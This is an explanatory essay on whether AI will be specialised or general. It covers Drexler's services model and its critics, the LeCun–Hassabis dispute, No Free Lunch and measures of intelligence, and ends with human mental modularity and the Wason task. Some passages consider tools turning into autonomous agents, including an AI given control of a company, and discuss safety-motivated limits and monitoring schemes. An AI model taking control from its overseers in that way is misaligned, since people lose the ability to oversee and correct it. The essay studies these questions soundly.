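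### Whether one trained system beats an assembly

Developers can build and test the parts of a system separately, or they can train the whole system at once to improve its final result, which is called *end-to-end training*. Shah expected assembled systems to come first, because they work with less data and computing power. As both grew, he expected end-to-end systems to replace them, one task after another, while people assembled new systems for tasks that were still too hard. (The "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton is a broader claim of the same kind.)

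Drexler granted that end-to-end training is powerful for a single task, but asked what it would mean for a system meant to do everything. Conversation, driving and AI research have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, and in 2017 researchers still found it hard to transfer learning even between similar games. He also argued that separate components can learn things that training on one task would miss. Driving data rarely shows children chasing balls into the road, but children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a car would benefit from a model of human behaviour trained on both settings. This example supports broad training data more than separate systems, since one large network could also learn from roads and playgrounds.

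About a month after the report, OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. With GPT-2's successors, developers found an unexpected answer to Drexler's question. They didn't need a measure of success for every task, because people had already written translations, legal arguments, computer programs and jokes, and a model has to pick up some of the skills behind these texts to predict them all. Developers then trained the models further to follow instructions.

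This also weakened Drexler's argument that combining a full range of services in one general agent would hide their complexity without reducing it, because the agent would still have to contain all their functions. That is true of the finished system, but developers don't have to design each function if training produces it. In 2023, Drexler accepted that language models had shown how one system can have broad abilities, and that this undercut his argument significantly, though not decisively.

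Ngo had given an economic reason to expect something like this. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is cheaper to build those once, and cheaper still if the resulting system can pick up new tasks without retraining. The strength of this argument depends on how much learning transfers between tasks. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, raised a similar point in *Book Review* (2019), his discussion of the report. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, so people rely on common sense acquired in thousands of other situations. Drexler answered that a system with such general knowledge can still provide a service. This is consistent with his definition, but he thereby gives up much of the forecast that services would be specialised and is left with the claim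 that such a system needn't be an agent.

### Whether tools turn into agents

The debate about agents is older than Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a *tool* like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) with one argument about economics and another about cognition.

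His economic argument is that an agent can act at once, while a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive. Ngo applied this to company management. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive and may hand control to one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

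Drexler thought people would hand decisions over to AI less often than his critics feared, because speed matters more in some decisions than in others. A missile defence system has to react before anyone can consider the options, so competition will push armed forces to automate it. Strategic decisions take months or years, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people a set of excellent options. Leaders would gain little by giving up the final choice, and most would want to keep it. This reply works well for a few large decisions but less well for the thousands of small ones in an ordinary business, where having an employee approve each step may cost more than the occasional mistake.

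Gwern argued that choosing actions helps a system think. An agent can decide which data to study, which experiment to run and which calculation deserves more time, so it should learn more than a system that accepts whatever it is given. Alexander wondered whether AI could do without such choices indefinitely, since human vision depends on choosing where to look, and people also choose which books to read and whose advice to seek. Drexler's report describes networks that learn by trial and error where to direct attention in an image or what to retrieve from memory, and he denied that such training has to produce an agent. A system can make choices about its own processing without having aims in the outside world, but that distinction is harder to maintain when the useful choice is to run an experiment or spend money.

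Alexander also asked whether agents might be easier to train than services. If developers let AI systems practise in simulated worlds, agent-like drives could appear for much the same reason they did in animals. He reached no firm view, but could not understand why Drexler expected no pressure to build agents if they were more effective.

None of these arguments requires an agent to be general. A program that trades only one kind of bond can act without approval, and a language model that only answers questions can be very general. Gwern's arguments count against Drexler's forecast about agents but not, by themselves, against specialised AI.

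### The forecast in 2026

Drexler was largely right about how companies would deliver AI. By 2026 they were selling coding, transcription, legal research and customer support as services, and they mostly released models as fixed versions, which they later replaced with newly trained ones. Specialised systems were also doing important scientific work. Ngo agreed in 2019 that services would probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, part of a later debate with Yudkowsky, he began by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with much less generality than people had expected.

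Drexler did not foresee that so many of the services would run on the same few models. In 2019 he wrote that AI systems were specialised and that generality was "a challenge, not a default". A law firm's contract checker and a bank's help desk may now use the same general model with different instructions, documents and tools. His own reasoning about cost helps to explain this. A developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its copies, and there are more copies if they can do different jobs.

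His example of driving and conversation has held up better. Companies that run driverless taxis still develop dedicated driving systems, although some of these now draw on general models. For example, Waymo built its research model EMMA (2024) on Google's Gemini and trained it to drive from camera images.

In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each change automatically and keeps the best ones. It found a faster method for a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened that training by about 1%. This is close to what Drexler predicted, because AI improved the development of AI through a bounded task with a clear test, and no system rewrote itself. But the proposals came from general models, whereas he had expected a varied set of specialised research tools.

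Drexler's forecast about agents has been his least accurate. Ordinary products now include general models that write code, run it and correct their own mistakes for hours without a person approving every step, and users evidently find them valuable. Most still work on tasks that a person has set, so they are not the self-modifying agents with open-ended goals that Drexler mainly had in mind. But developers made them by adding tools and instructions to a general model, without the conceptual breakthrough he thought general agents would need.

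Drexler revised his view in 2023. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many different services. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. But he noted that developers adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, which makes the models cheaper and more reliable, so generality can make specialisation easier.

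He therefore moved the division of labour from models to roles. In what he calls an *open agency*, some models propose plans, others look for flaws in them, people choose, and agents with limited tasks carry out the steps while other systems monitor the results. All the models could start as copies of one general model. The purpose of separating them is that people can inspect what passes between them and replace a part that fails. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than such an arrangement. (The patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues, which cites his 2019 report, also expects general capability from a group.)

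### Choosing specialised AI on purpose

Drexler's model was partly a recommendation, and he thought it would be easy to follow because it matched what developers were already doing. Developers are now building general agents, so people who want specialised AI for safety have to ask them to change course. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked them to do this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from systems with a high degree of all three. Under his proposal, developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of them, such as an expert system for protein design or a broad adviser that does not act on its own. To prevent systems from combining all three, he proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run models, and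 strict liability for harm from systems that do combine them.

Some proposals restrict an AI's autonomy but not its generality. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate how likely an answer is to be true, without pursuing goals. It would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but it could be extremely general rather than specialised, so it wouldn't address the worry that general systems are hard to test.

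The main objection to all these proposals is that competition pushes firms to build general agents. Suppose that two firms each earn 3 if both sell only narrow tools. If one builds a general agent, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both do, they earn 2 each, because they share the market and face more accidents. Each firm therefore earns more with a general agent whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), although both earn more if neither builds one than if both do. A liability rule that costs the builder of a general agent 3 reverses this, because the agent then earns 2 when narrow tools would earn 3, or −1 when they would earn 1.

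The rule works only if it applies to both firms, which is hard to arrange when they are in different countries. Ngo warned in 2019 against relying on global coordination to stop people from building unified agents, because people are generally bad at coordinating globally. He summarised Drexler's position as being that AI services would make such coordination easier by helping governments reach agreements and detect violations, as long as the governments had the political will.

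Enforcement has also become harder because a customer can turn a general model into an agent after it has passed every test. Training a large model takes a great deal of specialised hardware, which inspectors can count, but turning an existing model into an agent may take only a short program that gives it tools and runs it repeatedly. A limit on autonomy would therefore have to cover how people use models as well as how developers train them. A model trained only to predict protein structures would be much harder to turn into an agent.

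## The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis over general intelligence

People who propose limits on general AI assume that a system can be general. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies this. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he told the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to those who have it. (He had objected to the name before. In an earlier talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".)

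LeCun's main example was chess. He said people play it badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that many intellectual tasks are easy for computers while many physical ones are hard. Computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't match a cat's physical abilities.

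Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

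### What a Turing machine can do

The mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can do whatever any other Turing machine does when given a description of it. Brains and real computers have limited memory, so they can only approximate a universal machine.

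A person with enough paper could therefore play chess as well as the best engine, by working through the engine's program by hand. If the engine examines a million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the engine's search would take the person almost two years without sleep. Kelly made the same point about slow hardware in 2017. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that speed may be part of intelligence, and that the intelligence might lie in the program rather than in the machine that runs it.

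Hassabis was also talking about learning, which requires more than universality. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine and will run any chess program someone installs, but it won't come up with the program by itself. His remark about the invention of chess supports his view better than the appeal to Turing machines does. People invented the game, its strategies and eventually chess engines, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these.

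### Humans as specialists

LeCun set out his side at length in a February 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling people general: an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, and people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They find both reasons circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans have it. An ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, since computers play far better.

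These examples show how well people play chess, but generality is the range of things they can learn. Carlsen became very good at a game that played no part in human evolution, and most children can learn to play it passably. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a program much stronger than Carlsen is not particularly difficult to create. But people create those programs, so a broad mind that is mediocre at chess can make up for this by building a specialised program.

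They also argue that "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". As evidence, they cite the number of possible functions, or rules that assign an output to every input. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 30 yes/no facts contains more than a billion answers (2³⁰), and most such rules have no description much shorter than the full list. No human could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules in a lifetime. However, nearly all the rules that people can't learn are patternless, like a telephone directory with random numbers, and few people would want to learn one. Echolocation is a better example of a blind spot because it is useful.

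### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case for specialisation on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They take it to mean that no single algorithm works best for every problem. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the theorem more precisely, as showing that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible optimisation problems. Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples.

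Suppose there are three inputs, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A learner sees the outputs for inputs 1 and 2 and has to predict the output for input 3. One learner, the "repeater", always predicts that input 3 will have the same output as input 2.

| Outputs for inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Repeater's prediction for input 3 | Correct? | Equal weights | Regular functions favoured |
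|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 4 |

Whatever the learner sees, two functions still fit, and they give different outputs for input 3. For example, if both outputs were 1, only 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1 remain. Any prediction is right for one of these and wrong for the other. So when all eight functions are equally likely, the repeater averages 50%, as does every other predictor, including a "contrarian" that always predicts the opposite of the repeater.

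Now suppose that the two most regular functions, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, are each four times as likely as any of the others. The weights add up to 14, and the functions the repeater gets right account for 10 of that, so it now averages about 71%, while the contrarian averages 29%. The theorem's conclusion no longer follows, because it depended on giving every function the same weight.

If all functions were equally likely, no observation would help to predict anything else. A system that specialised in proteins would do no better on new proteins than a general model or random guessing. So the theorem doesn't favour specialists. It shows that a learner must assume something about the world, but the assumption can be very broad. A preference for simple patterns, for instance, may help with grammar, planetary orbits and chess. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* treats intelligence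 as suited to worlds with regularities rather than to every possible problem, which is close to what Hassabis had conceded.

### What remains of the case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument from limited resources that doesn't depend on the theorem. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at those. This rules out being good at everything. But a general model only has to cover a finite number of tasks, many of which have something in common.

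Suppose ten tasks share a pattern that takes 500 examples to learn, and each task needs another 50 examples of its own. A general model can learn all ten from 500 + 10 × 50 = 1,000 examples. Ten separate specialists need 550 each, or 5,500 in total. A developer who has only 1,000 examples could train one general model that does all ten tasks, or one specialist, with 450 examples left to improve it further. The specialist may well be better at its own task. Whether that is worth giving up the other nine depends on what users need and how much the extra 450 examples help.

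Goldfeder and colleagues also note that even classical planning problems quickly become too hard to solve in the worst case, and that a specialised agent can avoid some of this difficulty by considering fewer situations. This helps when the narrow field is also an easy one. But some narrow fields, such as scheduling, contain very hard problems that a specialist can't avoid.

Their main example is AlphaFold, and they conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. They allow an exception for a system that sends the two jobs to different internal parts, though this would still be one general model. They also accept Sutton's bitter lesson, that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They consider this compatible with specialisation, because a system with no built-in knowledge of proteins may still benefit from training only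 on proteins.

### Two measures of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of the universal intelligence that Hassabis mentioned. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The sum covers every computable environment in which the total reward is bounded. An environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, while one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, so success in the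 simpler one counts 128 times as much.

This treats environments the way the last column of the table treats functions. Because regular environments count for more, some agents are better than others overall. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure as infeasible because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment. But the formula doesn't require a minimum score, so an agent that does well in many simple environments can outscore its rivals even if it fails in most of the others. A more serious problem is that no program can calculate K for every environment. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing K with a computable measure, possibly one by Leonid Levin that also accounts for running time.

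In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far new situations differ from those it has met. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10,000. They are now equally skilled, but by this definition the first is more intelligent. Chollet thought that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with humans.

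### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think that a useful definition of AGI must be feasible and consistent (a definition that claims generality must really be general), and that researchers must be able to assess progress towards it. They find that every major definition fails at least one of these tests. Legg and Hutter's is not feasible, for the reason above. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, is inconsistent because humans are not general. OpenAI's is hard to assess because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. Chollet's is the closest to their own, but they also call it inconsistent because he grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

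The consistency test is the least convincing of the three. In ordinary use, "general" rarely means "without exception". A general hospital treats most illnesses, and it doesn't have to treat all of them to be called general. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe that humans are general, they may aim only to imitate humans and neglect useful things that humans can't do. That is a good reason to choose a wider goal, but it doesn't make the narrower one inconsistent.

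Their alternative is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

This measure is hard to apply, partly because of Kelly's problem of many dimensions. If two systems are each faster at different tasks, nobody can rank them without first deciding how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, and regard the choice as largely separate from their argument. Speed also depends on earlier training. A model that has already read millions of translations will pick up a new language pair quickly, and timing it won't show how much of that speed came from what it had already learned. Chollet's definition at least requires this information.

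They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build *world models*, internal models of how things behave that can be used to plan. They doubt that language models are the best route, because errors add up as a model produces text piece by piece. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun used the same formula that applies to Simon's watchmakers. With a 1% chance of error in each piece, a model would produce 1,000 correct pieces in a row as rarely as Tempus finishes a watch. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but a model that runs its code can find and fix a mistake, which makes it work more like Hora.

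### Whether a fast learner is a specialist

A system with SAI could learn to fold proteins, fold laundry or do almost anything else of value, though it might be good at only a few of these tasks at any given time. Most people who use "general" to describe an ability to learn would call such a system general.

| View | Tasks that count | What makes a system more intelligent or general |
|---|---|---|
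| Hassabis's Turing-machine sense | Anything computable | Being able to learn it in the end |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments, simple ones most | Earning more reward |
| Chollet | A stated range, such as human tasks | Gaining skill from less knowledge and experience |
| SAI | Human tasks and other useful ones | Learning faster |

Hassabis and LeCun are closer on learning than their exchange suggests. At the World Economic Forum in Davos a month later, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities and said current AI was "nowhere near" it (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He listed learning from a few examples and learning continuously among the missing abilities, and a system with SAI would need both. He had called foundation models approximate Turing machines in December, so by his own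 account that kind of generality isn't enough for AGI. The two men disagree more about how to get there. Hassabis thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, while LeCun said language models would never reach human-level intelligence and AI needs a different approach.

SAI also leaves open whether to use one system or many. A developer could train one copy for proteins and another for laundry, as in Drexler's scheme, where broad learning happens in the development process and each service stays narrow. Or a single system could learn both jobs and keep both skills. The specialisation that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend would be a real constraint only if learning one job made the system worse at the other (negative transfer), or if keeping both skills took too many resources.

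### The claim that general AI already exists

In the same month as the SAI paper, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), starts from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They assume that people have general intelligence, and although they consider the view that nobody does coherent, they set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either.

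In the university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence for general intelligence. A system at the lowest level can hold an adequate conversation. An expert-level system can win a gold medal at an academic olympiad and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. A superhuman system makes revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached expert level, and pointed out that people routinely credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

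Some replies concern how the models produce their answers. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that success on benchmarks doesn't establish flexible, reliable ability in new situations. In one comparison they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. This is a good reason to test a model on unfamiliar cases before trusting it. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, they cite estimates of how much work AI could do that date from 2023, before the models that Chen and colleagues had in mind.

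Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard that recent claims have weakened. The definition does require success across far more environments than any benchmark covers. But it is hard to reconcile with their objection to judging intelligence by behaviour, because the formula counts only the rewards an agent earns and places no limits on its internal workings.

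The philosopher Tim Maudlin took the objection about behaviour further on Daily Nous, writing that a large enough look-up table could in principle pass any test that uses a keyboard, although nobody would call the table intelligent. To answer every possible message of 100 characters drawn from 30 symbols, it would need about 10¹⁴⁸ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table could never exist and uses it only to show that the right output doesn't prove intelligence. By Chollet's definition, the table isn't intelligent because the people who filled it in supplied every answer in advance, so it acquired no skill of its own. But a customer who wanted contracts checked and letters translated could still use it for both. Whether one system will replace many specialists depends on what it can do reliably, and doubts about whether it thinks don't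 settle that.

Other critics questioned the definition. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. They had argued that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered every question by radio. Story replied that the alien might be intelligent and still lack general intelligence as they define it, if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. A model that met the rest of their definition but could not control a body would still leave physical tasks, such as folding laundry, to specialised robots.

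Chen and colleagues also address the complaint that language models need far more data than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. This is true of playing chess, but a coach who had to choose one of them to learn a new game would pick the faster learner. By Chollet's definition, and by the one that LeCun and his co-authors propose, the faster learner is more intelligent.

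## The human mind: specialised modules and the general factor

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about whether human intelligence is specialised or general, and psychologists have evidence for both descriptions. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, which suggests that the mind has separate parts. But people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests depend on something in common. These findings are compatible because specialised parts can share resources.

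### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of mental modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed nine typical features of modules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains in detail.

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system deals with a narrow subject, such as faces |
| Mandatory operation | It runs automatically, so English speakers can't hear English as mere noise |
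| Limited central accessibility | People can't observe its intermediate steps |
| Fast processing | It takes half a second or less |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't use what the person knows from elsewhere |
| Shallow outputs | It produces simple categories such as "dog", not theoretical ones such as "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuits |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it and spare other systems |
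| Characteristic development | It appears in children on a regular schedule |

A system counts as a module if it has most of these features to a fair degree. Fodor considered encapsulation the most important, and the Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates it. Two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system isn't using what that person knows.

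Fodor thought that perception and language are modular but that the central systems, which form beliefs and make plans, are not. Anything a person knows may be relevant to what they should believe. Tree rings, for example, preserve traces of ancient solar storms, so a fact about trees can help settle a question about the sun. People also prefer beliefs that are simple and fit with everything else they believe, and an encapsulated system couldn't check this because it can draw on only limited information. In Fodor's account, the mind therefore has specialised systems that supply information to a general reasoner, and he doubted that scientists would ever understand the reasoner well.

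Even perception may be less modular than Fodor thought. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, which is hard to explain if sight is encapsulated. A brain region once thought to deal only with faces also responds to cars and birds. Simon's idea of near-decomposability, in which parts interact only weakly, may describe such systems better than a strict list of modular features.

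### Modules throughout the mind

Other researchers extended the idea of modules to reasoning itself, including the psychologist Leda Cosmides, the anthropologist John Tooby, the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. Sperber's *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) describes his version of this view as "an extremist thesis".

Supporters of specialised modules argue mainly from evolution. Human ancestors repeatedly had to find food, avoid predators and choose mates. A system with built-in assumptions about one of these problems can solve it faster and more reliably than a general method, so natural selection should have produced many such systems. For example, suppose a plan has ten steps with five options at each. A method that assumes nothing has to consider 5¹⁰ plans, or almost ten million. If built-in knowledge rules out three options at each step, only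 2¹⁰ plans remain, or 1,024.

The example shows the value of specialised knowledge, but a general system can have that too. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialised programs might do as well as many separate devices. (Kelly used the Swiss Army knife to criticise general minds, but Cosmides and Tooby used it for a mind that works well because it has many special tools.)

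Carruthers also argued, much as Simon did in his parable of the watchmakers, that complex organisms evolve in small steps, so one part must be able to change without spoiling the others. However, many biological traits can't change separately. The number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical, and the growth of one brain area tends to affect others.

These writers also mean less by "module" than Fodor did. Carruthers dropped encapsulation and allowed modules to share components, and Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), defined modules by functional specialisation. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers described the mind as massively but "by no means wholly" modular. Some of the dispute is therefore about what "module" means, but the two sides still disagree about how much reasoning depends on mechanisms that handle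 only one subject.

Fodor replied that a wholly modular mind could not send each problem to the right module, because the part that did the sorting would have to handle problems of every kind and would therefore be general. Ngo made a similar objection to Drexler's AI services, arguing that an orchestrator would need broad knowledge. The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered Fodor that modules could work like enzymes, which float among many molecules and react only with those that fit. Each module would have access to a shared workspace and respond only to suitable information. This removes the need for a central dispatcher when a problem clearly fits one module. However, a neighbour's offer to repair a roof may concern friendship, trade and physical danger at once. Several modules would then respond, and the mind would still have to combine their responses or choose between them.

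The AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed a version of the modular mind as a guide to building machines. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described intelligence as the work of many small processes that are not themselves intelligent. He called these processes agents, although they are far simpler than the AI systems now called agents. When a child builds a tower, an agent called Builder activates others that begin the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. The agent that adds blocks activates others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky thought that minds develop partly by acquiring new managers for skills they already have. He showed how general ability could come from narrow parts, but his account was more a design than a tested theory of the brain.

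### The Wason selection task

Cosmides and Tooby chose reasoning to test their view because most people consider it a general ability. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) argue that if even reasoning has parts specialised for social exchange, any mechanisms of general intelligence must be relatively weak.

They used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must choose only the cards they need to turn over to check it. The right answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break the rule. Many people choose the 3, but no letter on its other side could break the rule. Only five of the first 128 students to try a similar version gave the right answer, according to *Tversky and Kahneman’s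 Cognitive Illusions*.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Nautilus reports that 75% of participants correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person, although the logic is the same as in the abstract version of the task.

*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and divided the rules into abstract ones, everyday factual ones (about travel, for instance), and *deontic* ones, which say what people must or may do. The table shows how often participants gave each of four common answers, using the letters and numbers from the example above.

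| Type of rule | D only | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Deontic | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

The percentages overstate how often people succeed because they leave out all other answers, which many experiments did not report separately. The advantage of deontic rules is still large.

Cosmides and Tooby attribute it to a system that evolved to detect cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it. Cooperation between unrelated individuals can't last if cheaters always get away with it. The system should therefore work on unfamiliar rules, and people do perform well on invented ones such as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root". It should also work independently of formal logic. When experimenters reversed a rule so that the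 logically correct cards no longer exposed cheaters, participants chose the cards that did.

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak gave a broader explanation, that people have a general scheme for reasoning about permission. Fodor also thought that people are good at checking all kinds of deontic rules. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, tested these explanations with rules that were all about permission but did not all involve cheating. One rule required members of a tribe to wear a red rock around the ankle when going out at night. The participants were students, who like going out, so the rule controlled access to a benefit, and 80% answered correctly. The figure was 52% when the rule applied to staying at home and 44% when it applied to taking out the rubbish.

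In another experiment, the rule was that only children who lived in Dover City could attend its excellent high school. Success was 68% when the people processing the applications were parents who might cheat for their own children. It fell to 45% when they were angry volunteers who might break the rule to cause trouble, and to 27% when they were absent-minded volunteers who might make mistakes. A general permission scheme doesn't explain these differences, because the rule and the possible violations were the same each time.

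But each group in the red-rock experiment had only 25 people, so the difference between 80% and 52% comes from seven participants. The success rates of 52% and 44% are also well above the 5–30% that Cosmides and colleagues give for factual rules, so something besides cheating may help. Safety rules also help. When the experimenters described taking out the rubbish as dangerous, success rose to 72%. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to a second specialised system, for avoiding hazards.

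Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the selection task. They favour a general one, in which intuition leads people to cards that match the rule and deliberation leads them to look for counterexamples (summarised in Khemlani, 2018, *50 years of the selection task*). Sperber also rejected the task as evidence for a cheater-detection module, although he believes the mind is modular. He and two colleagues wrote factual rules that made the counterexamples relevant, and most participants solved the task. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* gives another reason for caution, reporting that a problem's subject also affects the reasoning of language models, which did not evolve to detect cheaters. However, the models may have picked up the human pattern from the human writing they learned from.

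### Evidence from the brain

Brain injuries can show whether two abilities depend on different parts. If an injured patient can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise objects, faces may simply be harder to recognise. Researchers therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which another patient has the opposite problem. One such patient, C.K., recognised faces normally but had great difficulty with objects. Researchers have also found a double dissociation in memory. H.M. could hold a telephone number in mind for a short time but could not form new long-term memories of events, while K.F. could learn over the long term but could repeat only one or two digits he had just heard.

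Double dissociations are good evidence that damage can affect two abilities separately, but they don't prove that each ability has its own module. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged a simulated neural network that read both concrete and abstract words. The network became worse at reading one kind of word or the other depending on where he damaged it, although it had no separate module for either.

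The evidence is weaker for reasoning. R.M., a patient with brain damage, solved 70% of selection tasks about safety rules but only 39% of those about social exchange, which fits the idea of a cheater-detection system. But deficits in reasoning about exchange occur together with other social impairments (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so the damage may have affected a broader ability to understand people.

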